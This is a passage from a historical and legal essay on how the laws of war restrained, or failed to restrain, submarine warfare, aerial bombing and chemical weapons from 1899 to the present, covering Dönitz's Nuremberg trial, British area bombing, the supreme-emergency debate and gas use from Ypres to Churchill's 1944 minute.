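Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy, stood trial before the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg on charges that included waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 Protocol. His lawyer obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from its first day in the war. Holwitt adds that Nimitz expected his country to do so again in future wars.

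The tribunal declined to convict Dönitz for attacking armed British merchant ships, because Britain had made them part of its naval warning system. But it found breaches in the sinking of neutral ships without warning inside Germany's declared zones and in his orders against rescue. CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* quotes one of these orders, which told captains not to pick up survivors and to "have a care only for your own ship".

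The defence argued from necessity, claiming that a submarine's own safety had to come first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied, "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit" (quoted from the text on PHDN, a French history website). A captain who could not rescue a ship's crew was not allowed to sink the ship and had to let it pass. This strict answer matches the one given in the Hostage Case two years later.

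But the judges declined to base any of Dönitz's sentence on these breaches, because they were unwilling to punish him for something that American and British admirals had also ordered. They cited Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink every vessel found at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Dönitz served ten years for other crimes. The judges never held that the Allies' conduct had made his own lawful, and the Protocol remained law.

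### Why it worked against Japan

American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling about 4.8 million tons, according to Holwitt. Japan had begun the war with 6.3 million tons. By early 1945 almost no oil from South-East Asia was reaching Japan, and the campaign left soldiers and civilians starving. After the surrender, the Japanese cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping had been the greatest cause of defeat. The campaign probably would not have forced a surrender by itself, since the army had hoarded food and many of its leaders wanted to fight on even after the atomic bombs.

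Stark's planners forecast much less than Holtzendorff had. They hoped to weaken Japan while the main war went on elsewhere, so their plan could withstand a slow start. The campaign did start slowly, and faulty torpedoes, which ran too deep or failed to explode, hampered the submarines until October 1943. The submarines sank 180 ships in 1942, 335 in 1943 and 603 in 1944.

Japan was also slow to protect its shipping, unlike Britain in 1917. It did not begin systematic convoys until March 1944 and could not replace the ships it lost. Germany's campaign had risked bringing a powerful neutral into the war. The American campaign did not, because by December 1941 the last great power that could have entered over the rights of neutral shipping was the United States, which ordered the campaign.

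Holwitt thinks the breach was necessary. Under the old doctrine, American submarines could attack convoys, troopships and armed vessels but had to spare unarmed freighters sailing alone, as most Japanese merchant ships did until 1944. His case is better than Holtzendorff's, because in 1941 the American navy had no other way to reach Japan's trade. But he also reports that Japan's armed forces had requisitioned almost two thirds of the merchant fleet. A narrower exception for ships in military service might have covered a large part of the campaign, though a captain at a periscope could not easily have identified those ships.

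### The rule today

The 1936 Protocol is still in force, with 53 parties, according to the treaty record on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Its text has not changed, but lawyers now read it with a longer list of exceptions. The San Remo Manual, drawn up by legal and naval experts in 1994, repeats the duty to make the crew safe but allows attacks without warning on enemy merchant ships that carry troops or military materials, sail in a convoy escorted by warships, or have weapons that could damage a warship. The last exception settled the argument about guns on merchant ships in the submarine's favour. Holwitt finds even these rules unrealistic, because he doubts that the captain of a nuclear submarine would give up stealth to search a freighter.

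States have barely tested the rule with submarines since the Second World War. The Lieber Institute counted three torpedo attacks by submarines between 1945 and early 2025, all of which hit warships. A fourth followed on 4 March 2026, when an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate *Dena* off Sri Lanka. *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* (Kraska, 2026) argues that the Protocol protects merchant ships and has never protected warships. Accounts conflict on whether the crew had any warning, but the law did not require one.

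The recent attacks on merchant ships have come from surface ships, aircraft and drones, and the same article covers them. According to Air University's *Joint Force Enforces Maritime Blockade in Gulf of Oman, Globally*, a destroyer enforcing the American blockade of Iran in 2026 warned the Iranian container ship *Touska* for six hours, fired warning shots and told the crew to leave the engine room before disabling the engine with inert shells. This fits the exception for ships that persistently refuse to stop. In May an American aircraft fired a missile into the engine room of the Gambian-flagged *Lian Star* after more than twenty warnings. A writer for the legal forum Just Security argues that attacks like this on other countries' ships may violate the UN Charter, an objection separate from the one about warnings.

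Ukraine's attacks on two Gambian-flagged tankers in the Black Sea fit the rule less easily. The Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* classes the tankers as enemy merchant ships, which Ukraine could capture but, under the law of capture at sea, could sink or disable only after making their crews safe. Ukraine used explosive sea drones, which have no crew to search a ship and no room for survivors.

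## Aerial bombing from the first ban to area bombing, 1899 to 1945

States first banned bombing from the air in 1899, four years before the first aeroplane flew. Britain and the United States accepted a renewal of the ban in 1907, but in the Second World War they burned down more cities than anyone else. They came to bomb cities this way in small steps, and the argument for several of them was that bombers could not hit their targets.

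### The balloon declaration

Balloons had a poor record as weapons. In 1849 the Austrians besieging Venice launched paper balloons carrying explosives, and some drifted back and blew up over the Austrian lines. At the Hague peace conference of 1899 Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons or "other new methods of a similar nature", and the delegates were at first prepared to make it permanent. The American delegate William Crozier, an army captain, thought that bombs from balloons would probably hit people uninvolved in the fighting, which would bring no military advantage. But he expected the technology to improve, so he proposed limiting the ban to five years. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) notes that one early commentator credited Crozier with fighting for a permanent ban, while Royse described the Americans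 as the most active opponents of one.

France, Germany and Russia ratified the declaration. *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, a record in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, does not list Britain among the parties. The ban lapsed in September 1905.

By the second Hague conference in 1907, steerable airships had arrived, and the states that owned them no longer wanted the ban. France, then the leading air power, opposed renewing it, and Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan also stayed out. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907), Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the new declaration, and neither had much of an air force. The declaration was to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in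 force. But its participation clause required every belligerent to be a party, and Germany was not, so it could not restrain bombing in either world war. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

(It may matter again. Ukraine has been sending armed balloons into Russia, and the United States and China are both still parties to the declaration. Ted Richard, the American military lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute's article, wants Washington to withdraw formally so that it can use such balloons without looking like a lawbreaker.)

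The 1907 conference also extended the rule against bombarding undefended towns to bombardment "by whatever means", which put aircraft under the same rule as artillery. The rule made little sense for aircraft because it assumed that an army has no reason to shell a town it can walk into. An aircraft cannot occupy a town, and a city far behind the front might count as defended because it had a few guns.

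### The Hague air rules of 1923

In the First World War, German air raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain, and Allied raids killed 746 German civilians. *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, a study of British bombing policy by Gray, a retired RAF air commodore, describes a German raid on London's docks and warehouses in June 1917. The bombs hit a school in the East End and killed or injured 120 children.

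The Washington conference, which had failed to cap submarines, decided that banning military aircraft was impractical and passed the question to a commission of lawyers. Delegates from six countries met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 and drafted a code of air warfare. Under the code, the legality of bombing no longer depended on whether a town was defended but on whether the target was a military objective, meaning something whose destruction would give the attacker "a distinct military advantage". The phrase "military objective" came from the British, but the Americans thought it left too much to the commander's judgment and wanted a list of permitted targets, so Article 24 contains both the phrase and a list. The list covers military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines used for military purposes.

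The rules forbade the bombing of towns as such away from the land fighting. A crew could not attack a factory there if doing so meant bombing the surrounding civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, crews could bomb a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to its people. Article 22 banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians, and a state that broke Article 24 owed compensation (lagen.nu, *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy, 1923*, 1923).

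Under the duty to abstain, an attacker who cannot aim well enough has to leave the target alone. This works like the rule on rescue that the Nuremberg judges later applied to Dönitz.

No state ratified the rules. Britain, France and the Netherlands were especially opposed, although the Dutch delegates, like the Japanese, had earlier asked for a stricter ban. In 1930 a minister told the British parliament that the powers had not agreed on the draft and that Britain had therefore taken no steps to ratify it (Hansard, 1930). James Spaight, an Air Ministry official and lawyer who had served in the British delegation, predicted that in the next war "the cities will be bombed, whatever rule is laid down", because each side would want the effect on the other's morale. He still wanted rules. The RAF recommended his book to candidates for its staff college.

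Hardly anyone who discussed the rules in the British and American journals of the time considered people outside Europe. British aircraft had bombed Kabul and Jalalabad, and the RAF had formally begun to police Iraq from the air two months before the lawyers met. The RAF's 1922 operations manual had a separate chapter on aircraft in warfare "against an Uncivilised Enemy".

### Geneva and the police exception

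The League of Nations disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 with 59 states, considered a development limit as well as limits on use. The British Foreign Office suggested a complete ban on dropping bombs on another sovereign state's territory or shipping. In May Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then in the cabinet, proposed scrapping all military and naval aircraft. He saw that governments would also have to deal with civil aviation, since airliners can carry bombs. The cabinet was impressed, but the French "would have none of it".

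The Air Ministry disliked the idea as much as the French did. John Salmond, the head of the RAF, argued that a written ban was unlikely to survive the outbreak of war, since states had already renounced war itself in a 1928 pact. He added that any country at risk of attack would use every weapon it could find. His ministry preferred to ban attacks on civilians and set strict rules for other bombing. Gray finds no cynicism about this in the files, and he may be right, but the ministry was also recommending a limit that would let it keep its bombers.

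In July 1932 the conference agreed in principle on an absolute prohibition of air attacks against civilian populations. In March 1933 Britain submitted the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which proposed abolishing bombing from the air except for police purposes in outlying regions. The Press Association's *Aerial Bombing* reported that the exception "produced a storm" in May. Delegates asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy a fruit of civilisation denied to people nearer the capital.

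In parliamentary questions printed in Hansard (1933), the Conservative MP Harold Balfour defended the exception by calling aircraft the "sole economical means" of meeting Britain's treaty obligations in some territories and saying that ground troops would suffer heavier casualties. Anthony Eden, a junior foreign minister, defended it to a deputation of women by pointing to Britain's special responsibilities, according to British Wireless' *Bombs from the Air*.

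John Simon, the foreign secretary, said in Hansard (1934) that he did not think the exception created "any difficulty at all". The Spectator (1938) wrote that it had played an important part in the conference's failure, and recalled that Lord Londonderry, the air minister of the time, had boasted of saving the bomber. Dropping the exception would probably not have saved the conference, which effectively ended when Germany walked out in October 1933 after a long quarrel over its demand for equal arms and France's demand for security. But the exception meant that Britain was offering to give up bombing only in places where it might be bombed in return.

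### From Roosevelt's appeal to Mannheim

In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told parliament that no treaty governed air warfare but that three principles applied. Air forces must not deliberately attack civilians, must aim only at military objectives that they could identify, and must take reasonable care not to hit people nearby. That September Britain put much the same proposals to the League. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* described them as of "melancholy academic interest".

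The RAF accepted the restrictions for the time being. Its instructions of September 1938 limited the opening attacks of a war to targets that were military "on the narrowest interpretation", to keep the sympathy of neutral countries and give Germany no pretext for retaliation. Cyril Newall, by then head of the RAF, told his minister that the limits were unlikely to last but Britain could not be the first "to take the gloves off".

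On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked every belligerent to promise not to bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, on the understanding that its opponents would do the same. Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Within weeks Newall telegraphed the RAF commander in France that German conduct in Poland had released Britain from its promise. He wrote that British action now depended on "what it suits us to do", given the need to save resources, the likely retaliation and neutral opinion.

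Chamberlain's government did not follow him. Chamberlain thought having the moral right on its side would greatly help Britain in the war, and that if bombing started, Britain would benefit greatly from being able to blame Germany. Restraint also sacrificed little, since Bomber Command was too small and badly equipped to do much damage. It attacked German warships and dropped leaflets.

Germany invaded the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, the day Winston Churchill replaced Chamberlain. On 14 May, while Rotterdam's surrender was being negotiated, German bombers destroyed the city centre and killed nearly 900 people. The next day the War Cabinet allowed Bomber Command to attack Germany east of the Rhine, and that night about a hundred bombers set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr. The bombing of Rotterdam made the decision easier, but ministers had been discussing it for days because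 they wanted to relieve the armies in France. In June new instructions told the RAF to interpret "military" in the broadest sense.

On the night of 24 August German aircraft bombed central London, probably through a navigation error, and Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night. Hitler promised to wipe out British cities, and the Blitz began on 7 September. When Bomber Command asked to attack the "middle of Berlin", Newall changed the target to railway communications. By the end of October the official directive was to cause heavy destruction in large towns to show Germans what air bombardment could do. After the German raid on Coventry in November, Britain attacked Mannheim on 16 December. The historian Tami Davis Biddle, interviewed for *Morality of British area bombing*, identifies Mannheim as the first city the British attacked as a city.

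### The Butt Report and the directive of February 1942

Bomber Command began the war bombing by day, but it lost up to half the aircraft on some raids and switched to flying at night. Crews reported that they had hit their targets. In the summer of 1941 an aide to Churchill asked David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to check these reports. Butt compared them with about 650 photographs taken when the bombs dropped. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes his findings, dated 18 August 1941, as a rude shock.

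| Target or conditions | Attacking aircraft that got within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

A circle with a radius of five miles covers about 78 square miles, so a crew could miss a town completely and still be counted as successful. The figures also left out aircraft that had failed to attack anything.

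Under the 1923 rules, a force this inaccurate would have had to stop bombing targets in towns. Crozier had similarly said in 1899 that a weapon nobody could aim was not worth having. The RAF instead looked for targets large enough for its crews to hit. In September 1941 its planners extrapolated from the damage German raids had done in Britain and calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people, according to Military Wiki's *Butt Report*. At the time, Bomber Command could send out only a few hundred aircraft. Churchill doubted that the results would justify the effort, and for a few months the RAF was told to conserve its strength.

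The directive of 14 February 1942 ended the pause. It authorised Bomber Command to operate "without restriction" and made the main target the morale of enemy civilians, "in particular, of the industrial workers". The next day Charles Portal, now head of the RAF, asked his staff to make sure crews aimed at built-up areas, not at the dockyards or aircraft factories. Arthur Harris, whom people usually associate with the policy, took over Bomber Command about a week later.

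A new radio navigation aid, Gee, was supposed to help. According to the Government of Canada's official history of the Canadian air force, even a good Gee fix only placed an aircraft somewhere inside a diamond three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide. Crews could use it to find a city but not a factory.

In March, Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, made the most important calculation in defence of the policy. He assumed that each bomber would drop about 40 tons of bombs before the Germans shot it down, and that each ton would make 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected British factories to build 10,000 heavy bombers by mid-1943. If even half their bombs fell on the 58 largest German towns, about a third of the German population would lose their homes. Cherwell thought this would break the people's spirit, and he cited a study of bombed British towns.

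Two other government scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, checked the arithmetic and found the estimate of destroyed houses five or six times too high. After the war it turned out to be about ten times too high. Cherwell had cited the study of Hull and Birmingham before it was finished, and it found no sign of panic. Holtzendorff had at least been right about the tonnage his submarines would sink, but neither he nor Cherwell showed why a population under that kind of pressure would give up.

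Gray argues that the move to area bombing was inevitable, because Britain had to win, had no effective ally for much of the time and had no other way of hurting Germany. That describes Britain's position in 1940 better than in February 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war. The bombers also had other uses. For several months in 1941 the RAF had used them against German submarines and their bases, and the navy badly wanted more long-range aircraft over the Atlantic.

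### What the government told the public

British ministers never announced that the limit no longer applied. In October 1942 the RAF issued rules that confined bombing in occupied countries to identifiable military objectives, with reasonable care for civilians. The rules did not apply to Germany, Italy and Japan, on the ground that the enemy had begun unrestricted air warfare. American commanders in Europe adopted them too. But throughout 1943, when MPs asked about raids on German cities, the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, repeated that the targets were of military importance and that the policy had not changed.

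Harris objected to this because he thought it insulted his crews. Arthur Street, the senior official at the Air Ministry, told him that the devastation inevitably accompanied an attack on Germany's capacity to make war and was not an end in itself. Harris answered that it was "produced deliberately". He said his orders were to destroy the German economic system, including workers, houses and public utilities. Harris was more honest about what his aircraft were doing than Street, who wanted to avoid conflict with religious and humanitarian opinion.

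British and American bombers attacked Dresden on 13 and 14 February 1945 and killed about 25,000 people. An Associated Press report then said that Allied air chiefs had adopted "deliberate terror bombing". In January, Churchill had asked whether the cities of eastern Germany were not "especially attractive targets". In March he wrote a minute saying it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing terror, though under other pretexts". After Harris and Portal protested, he replaced it with a milder one that did not mention Dresden.

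### Supreme emergency

The best-known moral defence of the early bombing is in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He takes the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill, who used it in 1939 to argue for laying mines in neutral Norwegian waters. For Walzer, a supreme emergency requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, so the threat of ordinary defeat is not enough. He thinks Nazism was a danger of that kind, and that it may have been imminent while Britain stood alone with no other means of attacking Germany. He argues that a leader in that position may order the killing of innocent people, but still does wrong and carries the guilt. He sees Britain's failure to honour Harris after the war as an awkward admission of this.

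The exception is narrower than Kriegsraison, which could apply when only the aims of the war were at risk, and it lasts only as long as the emergency. Walzer thinks that the emergency had passed long before the bombing peaked, because Soviet and American strength had made a German victory unlikely, and that most of the civilians killed in the bombing therefore died without moral justification. The timing of the bombing supports him, since about 72 per cent of the bombs that fell on Germany fell after 1 July 1944.

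It is harder to say exactly when the exception ended. The philosopher John Rawls, who accepted it in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), thought it lasted from the fall of France until at least the end of 1941, when the Soviet army had stopped the first German assault, and possibly until the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943. If it ended in 1941, the directive of February 1942 came too late to fall under it, but if it lasted until Stalingrad, it still had about a year to run when the directive was issued. A wartime cabinet would find it easy to choose the later date.

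Other philosophers reject the exception altogether. In *Mr Truman's Degree* (1956), Elizabeth Anscombe protested against an honorary doctorate for the former president and argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. Tony Coady, in *Ethics* in 2004, asked why only states should have the excuse. If a threat to a community's survival permits terror bombing, then an armed group whose people face destruction can use the same argument for terrorism. Coady concludes that it is safer to let nobody use the excuse. Gray instead thinks it unfair to judge wartime planners by a theory that few people used at the time.

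Walzer describes the choice as a bet, in which a government commits a definite crime for a chance of preventing an immeasurable evil, so the odds of success matter. In 1940 and 1941, when the emergency was most plausible, Bomber Command mostly hit fields. It could not reliably destroy cities until 1943.

### What the bombing surveys found

The United States and Britain sent teams into Germany to measure the results of the bombing. The American survey found that German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, while the bombing grew heavier. It estimated that area raids cost Germany about 9 per cent of its production in 1943 and 17 per cent in 1944. The British survey estimated lower losses.

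Bombing lowered morale. RACHEL's *Area bombing directive*, an educational summary, reports the American survey's finding that people in bombed areas became fatalistic, apathetic and defeatist. But they kept going to work because they lived in a police state and needed their wages and rations. The 1942 directive was based on the assumption that miserable workers would stop working or turn on their government.

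Attacks on particular industries were more effective once they became possible. From May 1944 American and British bombers attacked synthetic oil plants, and German output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to about 5,000 in September. In the spring of 1944 Bomber Command also hit French railway yards far more accurately than Harris had said it could. So the original reason for attacking cities, that crews could find nothing smaller, had weakened considerably by the time of the heaviest attacks on cities.

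Defenders of the bombing reasonably reply that output would have grown faster without it. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the raids on the Ruhr in 1943 stopped the growth of German arms production for months. Germany also had to keep thousands of guns and most of its fighters at home. These were real military effects, but not the collapse that Cherwell and Portal had forecast.

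The death toll is also uncertain. Parks (1990), in *Air War and the Law of War*, quotes a West German figure of 500,000 civilians killed by hostile action, but notes that it includes deaths from causes other than bombing, such as the Soviet shelling of Berlin. More recent estimates of deaths from bombing range from about 350,000 to 400,000. Bomber Command lost more than 55,000 men.

### Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

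In 1937 the State Department condemned Japan's bombing of Chinese cities as contrary to law, and American airmen began the war believing in precision bombing. They flew by day and aimed at selected factories, but they had much the same trouble as the British. The Germans shot down 60 of the 291 bombers that raided the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt in one attack in October 1943. Cloud often hid the target, and crews then bombed by radar, which in practice meant bombing the town. Over the whole war, only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

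Bombing was even less accurate over Japan, where high-altitude winds scattered the bombs. Haywood Hansell, the general in charge, repeatedly failed to destroy the main aircraft-engine factory near Tokyo, and Curtis LeMay replaced him in January 1945. On the night of 9 March, LeMay sent 334 bombers low over Tokyo with incendiaries. The raid burned nearly 16 square miles and killed somewhere between 80,000 and 100,000 people. He justified it by arguing that Japanese industry depended on small workshops scattered among the houses. By August the Americans had burned more than sixty Japanese cities.

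The failure of precision bombing explains when the United States began firebombing Japanese cities better than it explains why. In 1943 the US Army built copies of Japanese houses in the Utah desert to find out which incendiaries burned them best. The plan, like Stark's submarine order, existed well before the occasion to use it.

The United States applied a similar formula to the atomic bomb. On 31 May 1945 a committee under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, agreed that the United States could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should try to make a deep psychological impression on as many people as possible. Stimson agreed with James Conant, the president of Harvard, that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. The plant let the committee describe the target as military, and the committee wanted the houses for the psychological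 effect. The bombs of 6 and 9 August killed roughly 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki by the end of the year.

In 1947 Stimson defended the atomic bombings by comparing them with an invasion, which he said might have caused over a million American casualties. The American bombing survey had concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. Historians have since criticised this conclusion because the survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders do not support such certainty. Stimson's comparison also left out the option of offering Japan different terms, though the Americans did let it keep its emperor in the end. Walzer argues that the Japanese threat never amounted to a supreme emergency, and that the Americans "owed the Japanese people an experiment in negotiation" before killing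 civilians to obtain unconditional surrender.

### The ban of 1977

The victors brought no charges at Nuremberg over the German bombing of cities. Such charges would have invited comparison with the Allies' own conduct, as Nimitz's answers had in the case of Dönitz. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 also left open whether area bombing was lawful. States banned it in Additional Protocol I of 1977. Article 51 counts as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats several clearly separated military objectives in a city, town or village as if they were one. An air force may still attack five factories in a city, but it may not bomb the whole area around them.

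The Protocol also revived much of the 1923 definition of a military objective, banned attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, and prohibited reprisals against them. It contains no exception for a supreme emergency.

By then air forces had less to lose from the ban. In 1972 American aircraft had used laser-guided bombs to bring down bridges in North Vietnam that years of ordinary bombing had failed to destroy. Even so, the United States has signed but never ratified the Protocol. Britain ratified it in 1998 but reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians. Britain and France both declared that the Protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons.

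## Chemical weapons from 1915 to the present

The 1899 Hague conference banned gas shells, but the ban failed in 1915, and by 1918 every major army in Europe was using gas. States then restored the ban, and it held much better in the next war. European armies fought the Second World War almost entirely without gas, although Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked and Churchill asked his staff to consider gassing German cities.

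### How Germany got round the declaration of 1899

The parties to the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration had a participation clause like the one in the St Petersburg Declaration. Solis notes in *Gas, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Treaties* that only the United States refused to sign. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no sense in sparing soldiers from suffocation when a navy could torpedo a ship at night and drown hundreds of sailors.

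German lawyers argued that the word "sole" allowed gas shells that also scattered fragments, and according to HistoryNet the British government had decided before 1914 that a shell combining explosive and tear gas would be lawful. The German army fired shells filled with irritants at the British in October 1914 and at the Russians in January 1915. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes both attacks as ineffective.

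The word "projectiles" left another loophole. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops directed by the chemist Fritz Haber opened rows of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. They released 160 tons, according to DIIS's *One hundred years of chemical weapons*. A cylinder is not a projectile, so Germany could claim it had kept its promise. World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* calls this argument disingenuous, and it also ignored the Hague Regulations, which separately banned poison and poisoned weapons. But lawyers before the war had mostly read that rule as covering wells, food and rivers. The French law professor Antoine Pillet still thought in 1918 that it covered only liquid and solid poisons.

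Germany also accused France of starting chemical warfare. The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* of 25 June 1915 printed French War Ministry instructions, dated two months before Ypres, for grenades and cartridges whose vapours irritated the eyes, nose and throat. The accusation was partly true, since French troops had used tear gas from August 1914. But the French instructions described the vapours as not deadly in small quantities, whereas chlorine destroys the lungs. Germany had to treat the qualification about small quantities as a confession that large quantities killed.

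The two defences are inconsistent. If gas from cylinders was lawful, Germany had no need to claim reprisal, and by claiming it Germany accepted that the rule applied. The legal historian Miloš Vec makes this point in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*, edited by Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017). He reports that historians have found no document from before the attack that explains the decision, and that modern scholars reject the reprisal claim. Haber told a parliamentary committee in 1923 that Erich von Falkenhayn, the army's chief of staff, had apparently reviewed the law himself and had no doubt that his orders complied with it. The army's practical motives are clearer. It wanted to break the deadlock in the trenches, and it feared running out of explosives.

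### What gas achieved

The chlorine opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the Germans could not exploit it, and they never had the advantage of surprise again. In The Trench's *Innocence Slaughtered*, the arms researcher Jean Pascal Zanders argues that the German commanders gave up any chance of a strategic result by setting only tactical goals for the attack.

The British released chlorine at Loos that September, and the French followed in early 1916. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German commander, had predicted in his diary before Ypres that if gas worked, the enemy would copy it and could use it far more often, because the wind in Flanders usually blew from the west.

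Lawyers and governments said surprisingly little. Vec found that the British commander in Flanders denounced the attack in a dispatch and that Lord Kitchener, the war minister, condemned it in parliament, but he found no official French protest. France concentrated on catching up with Germany in gas warfare. When the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to all the warring states in February 1918 to give up gas, the Allies called their own use a reprisal, as Germany had in 1915. By then the declaration had lapsed under its own terms, because the United States, which was not a party, had joined the war.

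Each new gas gave an army an advantage until the enemy found a way to protect its men. Germany used phosgene in December 1915, when the British already had a new protective hood, and mustard gas in July 1917. Mustard gas was harder to protect against because it burned the skin and stayed on the ground for days. DIIS puts total gas casualties in the war at 1.3 million, including more than 90,000 deaths. These figures are rough. 1914-1918-online finds dependable data for only four countries, which together had 496,000 casualties.

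Gas helped in some attacks. Austria-Hungary and Germany used it in October 1917 when they broke through the Italian line on the Isonzo, and Austrian newspapers celebrated the victory without mentioning the gas. But as Zanders writes in Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas*, gas never became the decisive weapon its proponents believed in.

### The Geneva Protocol and its reservations

The Washington treaty of 1922 that contained Root's submarine rules also banned gas, but it never took effect because France refused to ratify it. In June 1925 a conference in Geneva adopted nearly the same wording in a separate protocol. The parties to the Geneva Protocol accept a ban on using asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases in war, along with similar liquids, materials and devices, and extend the ban to bacteriological weapons. The drafters left out both "sole object" and "projectiles", so neither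 of the German readings would apply to the new text.

The Protocol bans only the use of gas, so states remained free to make and store as much as they liked. Many also narrowed their commitment when they ratified it. In 1926 France declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of others made similar reservations. In effect, these states promised only not to use gas first, so each had a reason to keep a stockpile.

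The reservations were narrower than a general right of reprisal, because only an enemy's use of the banned weapons could trigger them. The United States and Japan signed the Protocol without ratifying it. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the chemical industry and veterans' groups campaigned against ratification, and the Senate did not approve the Protocol until 1974.

### Italy in Ethiopia

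Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928 without reservation. It invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and Ethiopia joined the Protocol at about the same time. In late December Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas bombs, and later sprayed the gas on troops, villages, livestock and water. Historians' estimates of the amount range from about 300 to 500 tonnes. The Ethiopians had no gas of their own and almost no masks.

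Italy first denied the attacks and then defended them as reprisals. It accused the Ethiopians of mutilating prisoners, firing expanding bullets and misusing the Red Cross emblem, and argued that the Protocol did not take away its right to retaliate for these acts. The best-known case was Tito Minniti, an Italian airman whom Ethiopians captured and killed on 26 December.

The dates do not support this defence. Mussolini had authorised gas in a telegram of 27 October, as a last resort to overcome resistance or stop a counter-attack, and the first mustard bombs fell a few days before Minniti's capture. The telegram does not mention any Ethiopian crime.

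Italy would probably have won without gas, since it had hundreds of aircraft and Ethiopia had almost none, but gas made the victory faster. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion but had not cut off its oil. In June 1936 the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, described the spraying of gas to the League's assembly in Geneva. The League ended the sanctions the following month and never punished Italy for using gas. Italy's defence ministry did not admit the use of gas until 1996.

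### Churchill's minute of July 1944

Britain began the Second World War with a policy of using gas only in retaliation, but its leaders soon doubted it. In April 1940, according to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*, army and air force staff officers warned that the policy might not last once the fighting became less restrained. That June, with a German invasion likely, Churchill wrote that Britain need not wait for Germany to use gas before putting mustard gas on the landing beaches. By September, when he asked for plans to retaliate against German civilians, he again supported the policy. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes his instruction: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply".

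In May 1942 Churchill extended the threat to protect an ally, announcing that Britain would gas Germany if Hitler used gas on the Soviet Union. A catalogue entry of the Churchill Archives Centre (1942) records a letter from a member of parliament, John Tinker, who recommended replying with explosives instead. When Churchill heard a rumour in April 1943 that the Germans were about to use gas on the eastern front, he offered Stalin a new declaration.

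By the summer of 1944 Germany was firing V-1 flying bombs at London, and British intelligence expected rockets to follow. On 6 July Churchill sent a minute about gas to General Hastings Ismay, his chief staff officer. He would not use it unless it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He thought it absurd to consider morality when everybody had used gas in the last war without a word of complaint from moralists or the Church, and when the bombing of open cities, once forbidden, had become routine. He compared the change to fashions in the length of women's skirts. He overlooked the Red Cross's 1918 appeal against gas. He wanted the matter studied "in cold blood by sensible people". *Churchill's plans 'to drench Germany with poison gas' and anthrax* (Harris and Paxman, 2011) quotes him as saying that if Britain used gas it should do so "100%".

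The military planners replied on 26 July. Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) reports that they concluded, on military grounds alone, that starting a gas war would be counter-productive. They expected gas to slow the Allied armies, which were then trying to break out of Normandy, and Germany to retaliate with gas on London. They also thought the German police state would keep control of a gassed population more easily than the British government could.

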